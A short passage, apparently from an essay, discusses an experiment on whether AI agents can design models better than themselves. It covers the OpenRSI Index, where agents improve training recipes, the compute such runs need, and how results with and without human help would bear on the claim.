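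Parts of the experiment already exist. The OpenRSI Index, an early-stage project, has agents improve real training recipes and scores them against the human recipe they started from. One of its sample tasks takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, per run and trains models of up to about 2.5 billion weights. A model of that size is far less able than the agents that would design it, so even a complete success would not show an AI designing its equal. Models that can do the research cost too much for most outsiders to train, so for now probably only the largest AI companies could run the full experiment.

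If M₀ alone produced a model better than both itself and the rerun, the claim would be false even for AI working without people. If M₀ failed alone but succeeded with people, then people had contributed something it lacked, and the record of interventions might show what. That finding would be only about M₀, so a defender of the claim would still need an argument that no later model could supply the same thing.
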